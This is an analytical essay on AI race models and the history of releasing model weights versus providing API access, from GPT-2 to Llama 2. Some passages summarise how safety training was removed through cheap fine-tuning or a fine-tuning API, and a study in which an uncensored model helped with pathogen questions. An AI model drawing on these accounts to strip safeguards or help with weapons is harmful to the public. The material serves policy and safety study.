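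If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, it can cheat by racing and build a lead before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay before deployment is a year, that lead can reach six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is low, they race even when everything is visible, and if it is very high, they can hold back even when progress stays hidden. In the middle range, firms would therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by letting outside evaluators track it, which they can do without publishing any weights.

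### Competing with a free model

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* want to win, but a company also has to sell its models, which is harder when a similar one is free. In the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, jessicata (2024) argued from this that open models don't intensify a race and may weaken it.

The post imagines one company selling a closed model that cost *y* to train, while the best open model cost *x*. If a model that cost *y* is worth *f*(*y*) to a customer, the company can charge only *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), the extra value its model offers over the free one. A better free model therefore reduces the company's revenue. But upgrading to a bigger model that costs *z* would raise revenue per customer by *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*), which doesn't depend on *x* because the free model lowers the price of both closed models by the same amount.

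Suppose, for example, that a model that costs *y* to develop is worth √*y* to each of 100 customers over its lifetime. If the free model cost *x* to develop, the company's profit is 100(√*y* − √*x*) − *y*. This is greatest when √*y* is 50, so the company should spend 2,500 whatever the value of *x*.

| Cost of the free model | Best spend on the closed model | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (none exists)** | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
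| **100** | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| **400** | 2,500 | 3,000 | 500 |
| **625** | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| **900** | 2,500 | 2,000 | −500 |

Until the free model passes 625, the company spends exactly as much as it would without a competitor. After that, it is better off training nothing. So open models may drive some developers out without slowing the ones that stay. That could still improve safety, because in most versions of the Armstrong model, having fewer teams reduces the danger.

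An announcement that the free model will improve can slow even a company that stays in the market. Suppose the company has a model of size 900, the free model is size 400, and upgrading to size 2,500 costs 1,600, the difference between the company's old and new sizes. If the free model never changes, the upgrade raises revenue from 1,000 to 3,000, so the company goes ahead. If everyone knows that the free model will reach size 1,600 halfway through the period, the old model will earn 500 and then become worthless, while the upgraded one will earn 2,000 in total. The upgrade then adds 1,500 in revenue, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't upgrade.

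Readers of jessicata's post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* objected that open models may weaken the profit motive for racing and strengthen the strategic one. A government that believes it is hopelessly behind might spend its money elsewhere. If its researchers can learn from an open model and get close to the frontier, it may decide to spend far more on AI, and it cares much less than a company does about what customers will pay. Other readers pointed out that a developer who wants the prestige of having the best open model will hurry when a rival publishes a better one. jessicata had left out such motives. The post ends with a list of omissions, the first of which is how open models affect the ease of training closed ones.

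The market hasn't behaved much like the simple version of the model either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines what happened after the release of two Chinese open-weight models, R1 and Kimi K3. After R1, people used both open and closed models more, and demand for computing power did not fall. Many users kept paying several times the price of an open model for a closed one, partly because switching is expensive and partly because some want a supplier they can hold responsible. Kimi K3 was not cheap, because its price was in line with its abilities. Some American firms moved work to Chinese models to save money, so open models do put pressure on prices, but less than they would if customers saw the models as interchangeable.

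### Why a racing developer would open its model

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models when a developer that only wants to win would choose to publish, whereas both models above take open release as given. Each developer starts from some position in the race. Opening its AI model moves it forward, because outsiders help with bug fixes, improvements and a better reputation among recruits. Its rivals also move forward, because they can study the AI model and build on it. The race is winner-takes-all, so a developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival.

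A developer therefore opens its model if it gains more from the community than its best rival gains from the release. The table gives made-up numbers for three developers, each deciding whether to open its model while the other two stay closed.

| Developer | Starting position | Own gain from opening | Best rival's gain | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Second** | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
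| **Laggard** | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

Only the lagging developer releases its model openly, because the leader has little to learn from that model and the laggard needs any help it can get. Mladenovic and colleagues think this is the usual pattern, and it fits the market of December 2026, where the developers of open models are the ones trying to catch up.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from an economic model of profit-maximising firms. In it, a firm has good reason to keep its AI model closed if that model is far better than the best open one, or if the firm is very small or very large.

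The calculation becomes difficult with many developers because one developer's release can change who another's best rival is. Mladenovic and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a stable outcome in which any developer opens its model, so no known method is fast for every large case. Standard software can solve small cases. A stable outcome always exists if developers can open their models partially, for example by publishing weights but withholding data.

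The model includes neither disasters nor precautions. It treats total scientific progress as the goal, whereas people who favour closed development for safety's sake often want progress to be slower. But it does show how self-interest could explain both choices. A leader in the model keeps its weights private to avoid losing the race, and a laggard publishes to catch up, so neither decision is evidence of concern for anyone else.

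### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-sided collective action problem in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other.

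In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*.

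Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.25 × 8, or 2 points, before subtracting the loss from the risk. If that loss is 1 point, the country accelerates. If it is 3, the country would rather hold back, provided that the other country does too. The second case is a coordination game, in which both countries may end up holding back or both may end up racing. A country that expects the other to accelerate would lose 2 points by holding back and still bear the full loss from the risk, so it races as well.

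*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. In RAND's model, this is true only once the other country is racing. While both are holding back, the size does matter, because a country that accelerates creates a danger that wasn't there before.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that public debate mostly ignores the coordination game. Its model compares the value of winning with the harm of losing control of the AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. One reader replied that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, especially for a leader who hoped that superintelligence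 would cure ageing, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having good reason to, so a rival's effort doesn't show that racing is wise. For example, cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates before knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

The effect of secrecy depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races even if it knows that its rival has stopped, so transparency alone does not change its decision. In a coordination game, each side holds back only if it believes the other is doing the same, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation will need ways to verify this. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that secrecy can hinder trust.

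### The assumptions that divide the models

The models differ most on what happens when nobody has a lead. In the Armstrong model, two hostile teams with equal capabilities and full knowledge of each other take no precautions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that removing every lead can slow developers to the pace they would choose together.

Gan models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up alone arrives earlier and is more likely to win the prize, but it considers only a third of the danger it adds. If every laboratory instead publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each laboratory's work also brings the arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the benefit of speed is again in proportion to the danger.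 In the main scenario, racing laboratories get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while laboratories at the coordinated pace take 69 months with a 6% chance. Gan took the racing figures from an existing scenario and fitted the model to them, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

The two models differ on whether a developer can still pull ahead after sharing its work. In Armstrong's model, a team can do so by dropping precautions, and the temptation grows as the teams get closer. In Gan's model, any discovery reaches the other laboratories at once, so none can pull ahead. Real open releases, such as Moonshot's delayed and partial release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, are much closer to Armstrong's model. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research restore part of the incentive to race, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals,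 whom the model omits. Gan's result therefore supports a binding agreement to publish everything more than it supports publishing one model's weights.

The models also make different assumptions about how developers use a lead. In the Armstrong model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, up to the point of full precautions, because a disaster would harm it too and it has no other use for the lead. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of each laboratory's computing power, and jessicata's company doesn't do any. If real leaders use their extra time mainly to earn money or extend the lead, halving the lead harms the public much less than the first table suggests.

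The free-model argument applies to a company that must recover its training costs from customers. A government, or a company whose investors will pay almost anything to be first, behaves more like one of Armstrong's teams, and a rival's open model mostly gives it a head start.

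## 2018 to 2022: from open publication to paid access

In 2018 OpenAI made public what its founders had agreed in private in 2016, that they would share less as they got closer to advanced AI. In its Charter, a page of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This passage comes under the heading "Cooperative orientation", so OpenAI was already presenting secrecy about capabilities as compatible with cooperation. Elsewhere, the Charter promises to help a careful rival that is close to building advanced AI. Like Sutskever's email, the Charter sets no test for when to hold something back.

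### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first acted on the clause less than a year later, with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could often continue the text for a page or more. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

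OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would withhold the full model's weights, training data and training code, and publish a technical paper and a much smaller model. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI admitted that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

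In February OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, it adopted a "staged release" policy, under which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| **May** | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, a basic detector |
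| **August** | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, model contract for sharing with researchers |
| **November** | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector, notes on the model's biases |

Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from a model that size, how soon someone else would publish a similar one, whether anyone was misusing the versions already out, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It also gave unreleased versions to outside researchers, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was fine-tuned.

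The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The researchers also had people rate the credibility of text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model made it more willing to publish the full model.

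This was an early use of what people now call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. But OpenAI itself had published the 774-million model three months earlier. The full model scored 0.19 higher than that model, but 0.84 higher than the one released in May. If a developer compares each stage only with the one before, it can release a dangerous model in steps that each look harmless.

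The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine-written articles, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. At 99.9% accuracy, it would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more. It published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that publishing it would help people evade it.

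Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is weak evidence of safety, because people could run the published versions on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

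### Other people's copies

A day after OpenAI announced the policy, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, later applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI and disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

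The delay could work only if everyone else able to build such a model also held back, and for six months they did. The company Hugging Face decided not to publish the large version of a GPT-2 model it had worked on. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model they had built to generate fake news for study. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size model. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

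Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students, who had never worked on language models, adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests. They argued that withholding GPT-2 gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

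Connor Leahy, who had also built a replica that year, decided not to release it. In an *Addendum* on its quality, Leahy wrote that even an imperfect copy might save someone a lot of computing when building a stronger model.

The payoff table has two players, developers A and B, but the GPT-2 release involved at least six, any of whom could end the restraint for everybody. OpenAI had no way to punish or reward the others. By November, other groups had released larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to provide a full example of the process.

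OpenAI kept the idea that society should encounter more capable models gradually, and later called it "iterative deployment". It still described this as a long-held strategy in its 2026 principles, according to index.vn. The Brown students' dataset also remained in use after the dispute, with close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By 2024 a programmer could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

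Jack Clark, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and then moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. He thought someone could be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when, which is a problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark had been an early supporter of regulating large training runs, but he now warned that governments rarely give back powers they are given.

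### When publication helps defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous, and that this was a reason for openness, because defenders needed to study the tools. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether that reasoning carries over from software flaws to AI.

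On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether the attacker could use it. Publication does little for a government laboratory that could make the discovery itself, or for somebody who can't follow the paper. It does most for people in between, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps skilled researchers who hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

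Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know of the danger, a remedy exists, and they can get people to adopt it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and millions of computers then install it automatically. But when a researcher published a method in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key, there was no cheap fix, because owners would have had to replace their locks. Publishing instructions for building a uranium centrifuge wouldn't help defenders, because that knowledge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker.

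Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse were often hard to fix, more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would be expensive, intrude on privacy and raise false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to pick out the fakes that get past it. Grover's developers found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained it on many of them.

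They tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more than it helped defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits to science or the economy, which might still make a publication worthwhile if it fails their test.

The most disputable part of the framework is its response to the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. It tells researchers to ignore that excuse and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This cooperative rule makes sense for a field that is choosing a norm, since otherwise everybody can publish on the grounds that everybody else will. But a single developer can't use it to work out what its own restraint will achieve. With GPT-2, restraint achieved a delay of some months, and the Brown students could say with some justification that many others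 would have done what they did.

### GPT-3 and the first paid API

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a much stronger model, through an API without publishing its weights. Customers had to apply for access, at first to a private trial. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for using an API. Selling access would help pay for its research, including safety research. Few besides larger companies could have used the weights, because the models were so large and expensive to run. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas it could not change people's access to an open model that turned out to be harmful. OpenAI (2024) quoted the reasons about money and misuse when it recounted this history to the US government, but left out the one about size.

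The argument about size is in some tension with the argument about misuse. If only large companies could run GPT-3, an ordinary spammer could not have run it at home. But the spammer could have rented it from a less scrupulous company that had downloaded the weights, so publishing them would still have weakened OpenAI's control.

Money had become more important to OpenAI since GPT-2's announcement. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to The Fletcher School. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API, and that month it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Withholding GPT-2's weights had brought OpenAI some publicity but no sales. Withholding GPT-3's weights no longer required a sacrifice, because they were worth money as long as they stayed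 private.

OpenAI's stated concern about misuse affected how it ran the business. It reviewed every application before launch and was wary of programs that let users generate unlimited text on any topic, though many customers would have paid for them. A company that cared only about income would probably have been less strict.

### What an API lets a developer do

Screening applicants was OpenAI's first chance to stop someone from using GPT-3 to write advertisements for a fake medicine. OpenAI asked applicants what their program did, how open-ended it was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Screening works less well on people who lie, and it can keep out people with good intentions. OpenAI started its programme for academics with very few researchers, although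 tens of thousands had applied, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

After granting a customer access, the developer can log requests and compare them with what the customer promised. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that is supposed to answer only questions about mathematics. Its maker puts each question into a template with examples of the bot declining to discuss anything else. If the maker stops using the template without telling OpenAI, OpenAI can see the change. But logs don't show the customer's intentions. A paragraph praising a pill looks much the same whether or not the pill works, and the developer can't track the text after the customer receives it.

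**Filters** automatically block certain requests or answers. A developer can also limit what a service can do, as Google did by offering facial recognition that worked only on a particular set of celebrities. Filters sometimes block acceptable content and miss harmful content, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that it is difficult to classify individual outputs reliably.

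The developer can **limit volume** by capping the number of requests or the length of answers. Caps can hinder a spammer, who needs thousands of messages, and they slow down anyone trying to copy the model by distillation, but they do little against someone who needs one harmful answer. OpenAI restricted the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, then found in a trial that the restriction had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

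The developer can also patch the model for all its customers, because there is only one copy to change, though it can only patch problems it has noticed. OpenAI thought of GPT-3 as a research project while building it, and did not filter toxic text from the training data as aggressively as it might have. It filtered more for later models, and offered customers versions called InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions, which they overwhelmingly preferred.

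Finally, the developer can **withdraw** access from one customer or from everyone. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI later cut off access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for hackers working for several governments. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. But a banned customer keeps whatever the model has already written, and can go to another developer or use an open model. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses all six powers over the stolen copy.

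After two years of running the API, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Few of them resembled the propagandists it had prepared for. It had not expected so many people to promote dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies, and it reacted more slowly where it had no clear policy. This is decent evidence that an API helps a developer discover misuse it failed to predict. It does not show how much harm the bans prevented, because OpenAI gave no figures for the misuse it missed or for what banned users did next.

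By March 2022, OpenAI was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list for people in supported countries. Its other controls lasted longer, and OpenAI (2025) still listed monitoring and enforcement among its practices. Later evidence from OpenAI and its competitors gives a better idea of how well these practices work.

### Access to the tool without the file

Shevlane turned this practice into a general theory. A model's weights are both information that people can copy and study and a tool they can use, for example to write an essay or sort photographs. Publishing the weights gives people both. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild or alter it, much as a laboratory can print DNA for customers and check their orders without giving them the printer.

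Shevlane thought that developers could not get the same result by choosing which information to publish, because no amount of information lets people do only good things with a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Shevlane put GPT-2's staged release in the same category. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general, and OpenAI had no control over any version once it was released.

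Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls restrict who may do what with the model. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own. Shevlane also described ways to protect a model that runs on the user's machine, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins the model, but he thought this would be difficult.

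One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power, including over who may study their products. Shevlane's first answer was that others could make the decisions. Governments could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* had similarly proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who could test a new model early. Testers picked by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

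Shevlane also questioned whether publishing models spreads power. Anyone who downloads a model can use it but gains no say in how others use it. Some tools mainly help people who are already powerful. For example, the police would still make the arrests if everyone could buy handcuffs, and an employee who downloads worker-monitoring software can't use it to monitor their employer.

The handcuffs example is a good reply to the claim that open release always makes society more equal, but it is less convincing for a writing or programming tool, which is useful to almost anyone. Proposing that someone other than the developer control access concedes much of the objection, because in 2022 OpenAI, not a government or an independent board, decided who could use GPT-3.

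### EleutherAI, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

Leahy had kept a replica of GPT-2 private in 2019, but in July 2020, a month after the API opened, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group, EleutherAI, published a large training dataset at the end of that year and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. In early 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

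In a post, EleutherAI gave a safety argument for its plan to release such a model. It thought the first transformative AI might be little more than a larger GPT-3, so researchers needed to study models of this kind before they became dangerous. Some of that work, especially interpretability (finding out how a model works internally), required the weights. Researchers also needed large models, because some abilities did not appear in small ones. Members also told VentureBeat that they wanted academics to have access, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

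Shevlane proposed instead that outside researchers send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the results. This might have answered much of EleutherAI's argument if it had been available, but in 2020 OpenAI had only a small programme with a very long waiting list.

EleutherAI also claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get these abilities by building a bigger model. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and saw little hope of keeping the technology from them. This argument assumes that these actors are rich, like governments running propaganda campaigns, and so gain little from free weights. That assumption was reasonable for propaganda, but it may not hold for other kinds of harm. If some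 of the most dangerous actors are poor, they are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and free weights help them a great deal.

EleutherAI compared the alarm about language models to security theatre, since a large company gives up little by putting its model behind a commercial API and claiming to have contributed to safety. It had a fair point about how little the company gives up, but the hundreds of misusers OpenAI stopped suggest that the controls were not only for show. EleutherAI still would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. It was confident about models like GPT-3 partly because GPT-3 already existed and had not taken over the world, which gives some reassurance about takeover but doesn't address the risk of fraud.

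In July 2022, the BigScience project released BLOOM, a fully open model comparable to GPT-3. More than 1,000 researchers had worked on it, and it could write in 46 languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. In an essay for Chatham House, supporters of open-source AI present BLOOM as proof that development need not be concentrated in a few companies. BLOOM came about two years after GPT-3, whereas the Brown students had needed only six months to match GPT-2. OpenAI had described its methods in both cases, so the longer delay was probably due more to the cost of training than to secrecy.

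Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, also became open in 2022. Its developer, Stability AI, planned to let people use the model on the company's servers before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. A staged release depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer chooses to publish them.

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. By then the public could download many large models, and EleutherAI turned from building them to studying them. It later published the Pythia models with snapshots from throughout their training, which let researchers study how a model learns. One of its current projects is to develop safeguards that keep working after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model.

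## 2023 and 2024: public weights and the first attempts to measure the added risk

In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta was offering to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. People passed copies around by peer-to-peer file sharing. Meta had not planned to publish the weights, unlike Stability AI, which had lost control of Stable Diffusion's weights shortly before it planned to release them. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released LLaMA.

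Meta had asked people to apply, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, but one wrongly approved applicant could give LLaMA to everyone for good.

OpenAI became more secretive that same month, releasing GPT-4 without disclosing how it had trained the model. Meta, by contrast, published Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download. The largest version had 70 billion weights.

### Removing the safeguards

Meta had trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Within two days of the release, people had published "uncensored" versions of a small Llama 2 model. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest chat model for less than $200, and Yang and colleagues showed that about a hundred examples were enough to subvert a model's safety training.

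Fine-tuning could also remove a closed model's safeguards if its developer sold fine-tuning as a service. Zhan and colleagues did this to one closed model through its fine-tuning API. By late 2023 neither open nor closed models had reliable safeguards, but developers could still repair those of closed models.

### The case for holding some models back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors published in 2023, argued that developers should not release every model just because openness had worked well for software. The authors thought some models likely to appear soon could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that capable.

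They expected publishing weights to favour attackers more as models improved, extending an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe had made in 2020 about publishing AI research. An attacker can fine-tune a model to add dangerous abilities as well as to remove safeguards. Researchers need a lot of time to find a model's flaws and often have no simple fix for them. Even when a developer has a fix, it can't make users install it, and malicious users have every reason not to.

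They also thought that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and a public say in how companies govern their models. They recommended that developers assess what a model could do after a malicious user had fine-tuned it, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. Their main recommendation was only to recognise that some highly capable models would be too risky to release, "at least initially", since society might later cope with them better.

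The claim that some models are too dangerous to release openly is hard to reject. Even EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights. People disagreed about which models were too dangerous and who should decide.

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, the co-founder of fast.ai who had reported academics' reactions to GPT-2, responded in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* to proposals that governments license the developers of the most capable models. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If the law required such a guarantee, the maker could comply only by keeping the model private and selling restricted products built on it. Howard worried that a few companies, and the governments that supervise them, would then have the full model while everybody else had a limited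 version.

Howard's argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful. If a model is as dangerous as supporters of licensing fear, whoever has sole use of it has enormous power over everyone else. Others will want that power and try to steal the model or take over the institutions that hold it. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep models widely available, so that the many people who mean well could use them to defend society.

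This is close to what Altman told Levy in 2015, and Bostrom's objection about engineered microorganisms still applies. But Howard's warning about monopoly does not depend on that argument, and restricting models to stop a terrorist does not address it. Kapoor and colleagues agreed with Howard that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave, but they doubted that open models would reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

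### Seventeen people and a "Spicy" model

Biological weapons were the hardest case for supporters of open release, and two groups soon ran experiments on that risk. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, asked 17 people in the Boston area to spend one to three hours finding out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers chose that virus partly because people now have some immunity to it. The virologists and other experts they consulted estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

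Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model and could also search the web. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. The "Spicy" version was uncensored, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. The researchers told participants to make their pretended bad intentions obvious, so that even a 2023 model's imperfect safeguards would catch their requests. This was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request.

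Base almost always refused, and Spicy almost always tried to help. No participant obtained everything they needed, although one came very close. The researchers could get all the key information from Spicy in less than an hour, but they already knew which of its answers were wrong. The participants didn't know this and wasted a lot of time on invented references. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference.

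Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, while training the model had cost roughly $5 million. Gopal and colleagues concluded that no safeguards, however good, would matter if a developer released the weights of a sufficiently capable future model. They wanted developers who released weights, or failed to secure them, to be liable for catastrophes that followed, and to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to find out how dangerous each model was.

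The experiment is good evidence that an uncensored model answers questions a censored one refuses, but others had already shown this. It had no comparison group with only internet access, so it is poor evidence that the model made an attack more feasible. Some of the participants' progress may have come from their own searches and knowledge of biology.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They claimed only that a model makes the information easier to find and understand, which is why people use models for harmless questions too, and not that it was unavailable elsewhere. Jasper Götting of the non-profit SecureBio made much the same point to Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that typing one question and getting a synthesised answer is quite different from hunting for the pieces. That seems right, but the study had no internet-only group, so it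 couldn't measure how much that convenience helped.

### RAND's planning trial

RAND ran a trial that did have a control group without a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios involved groups such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

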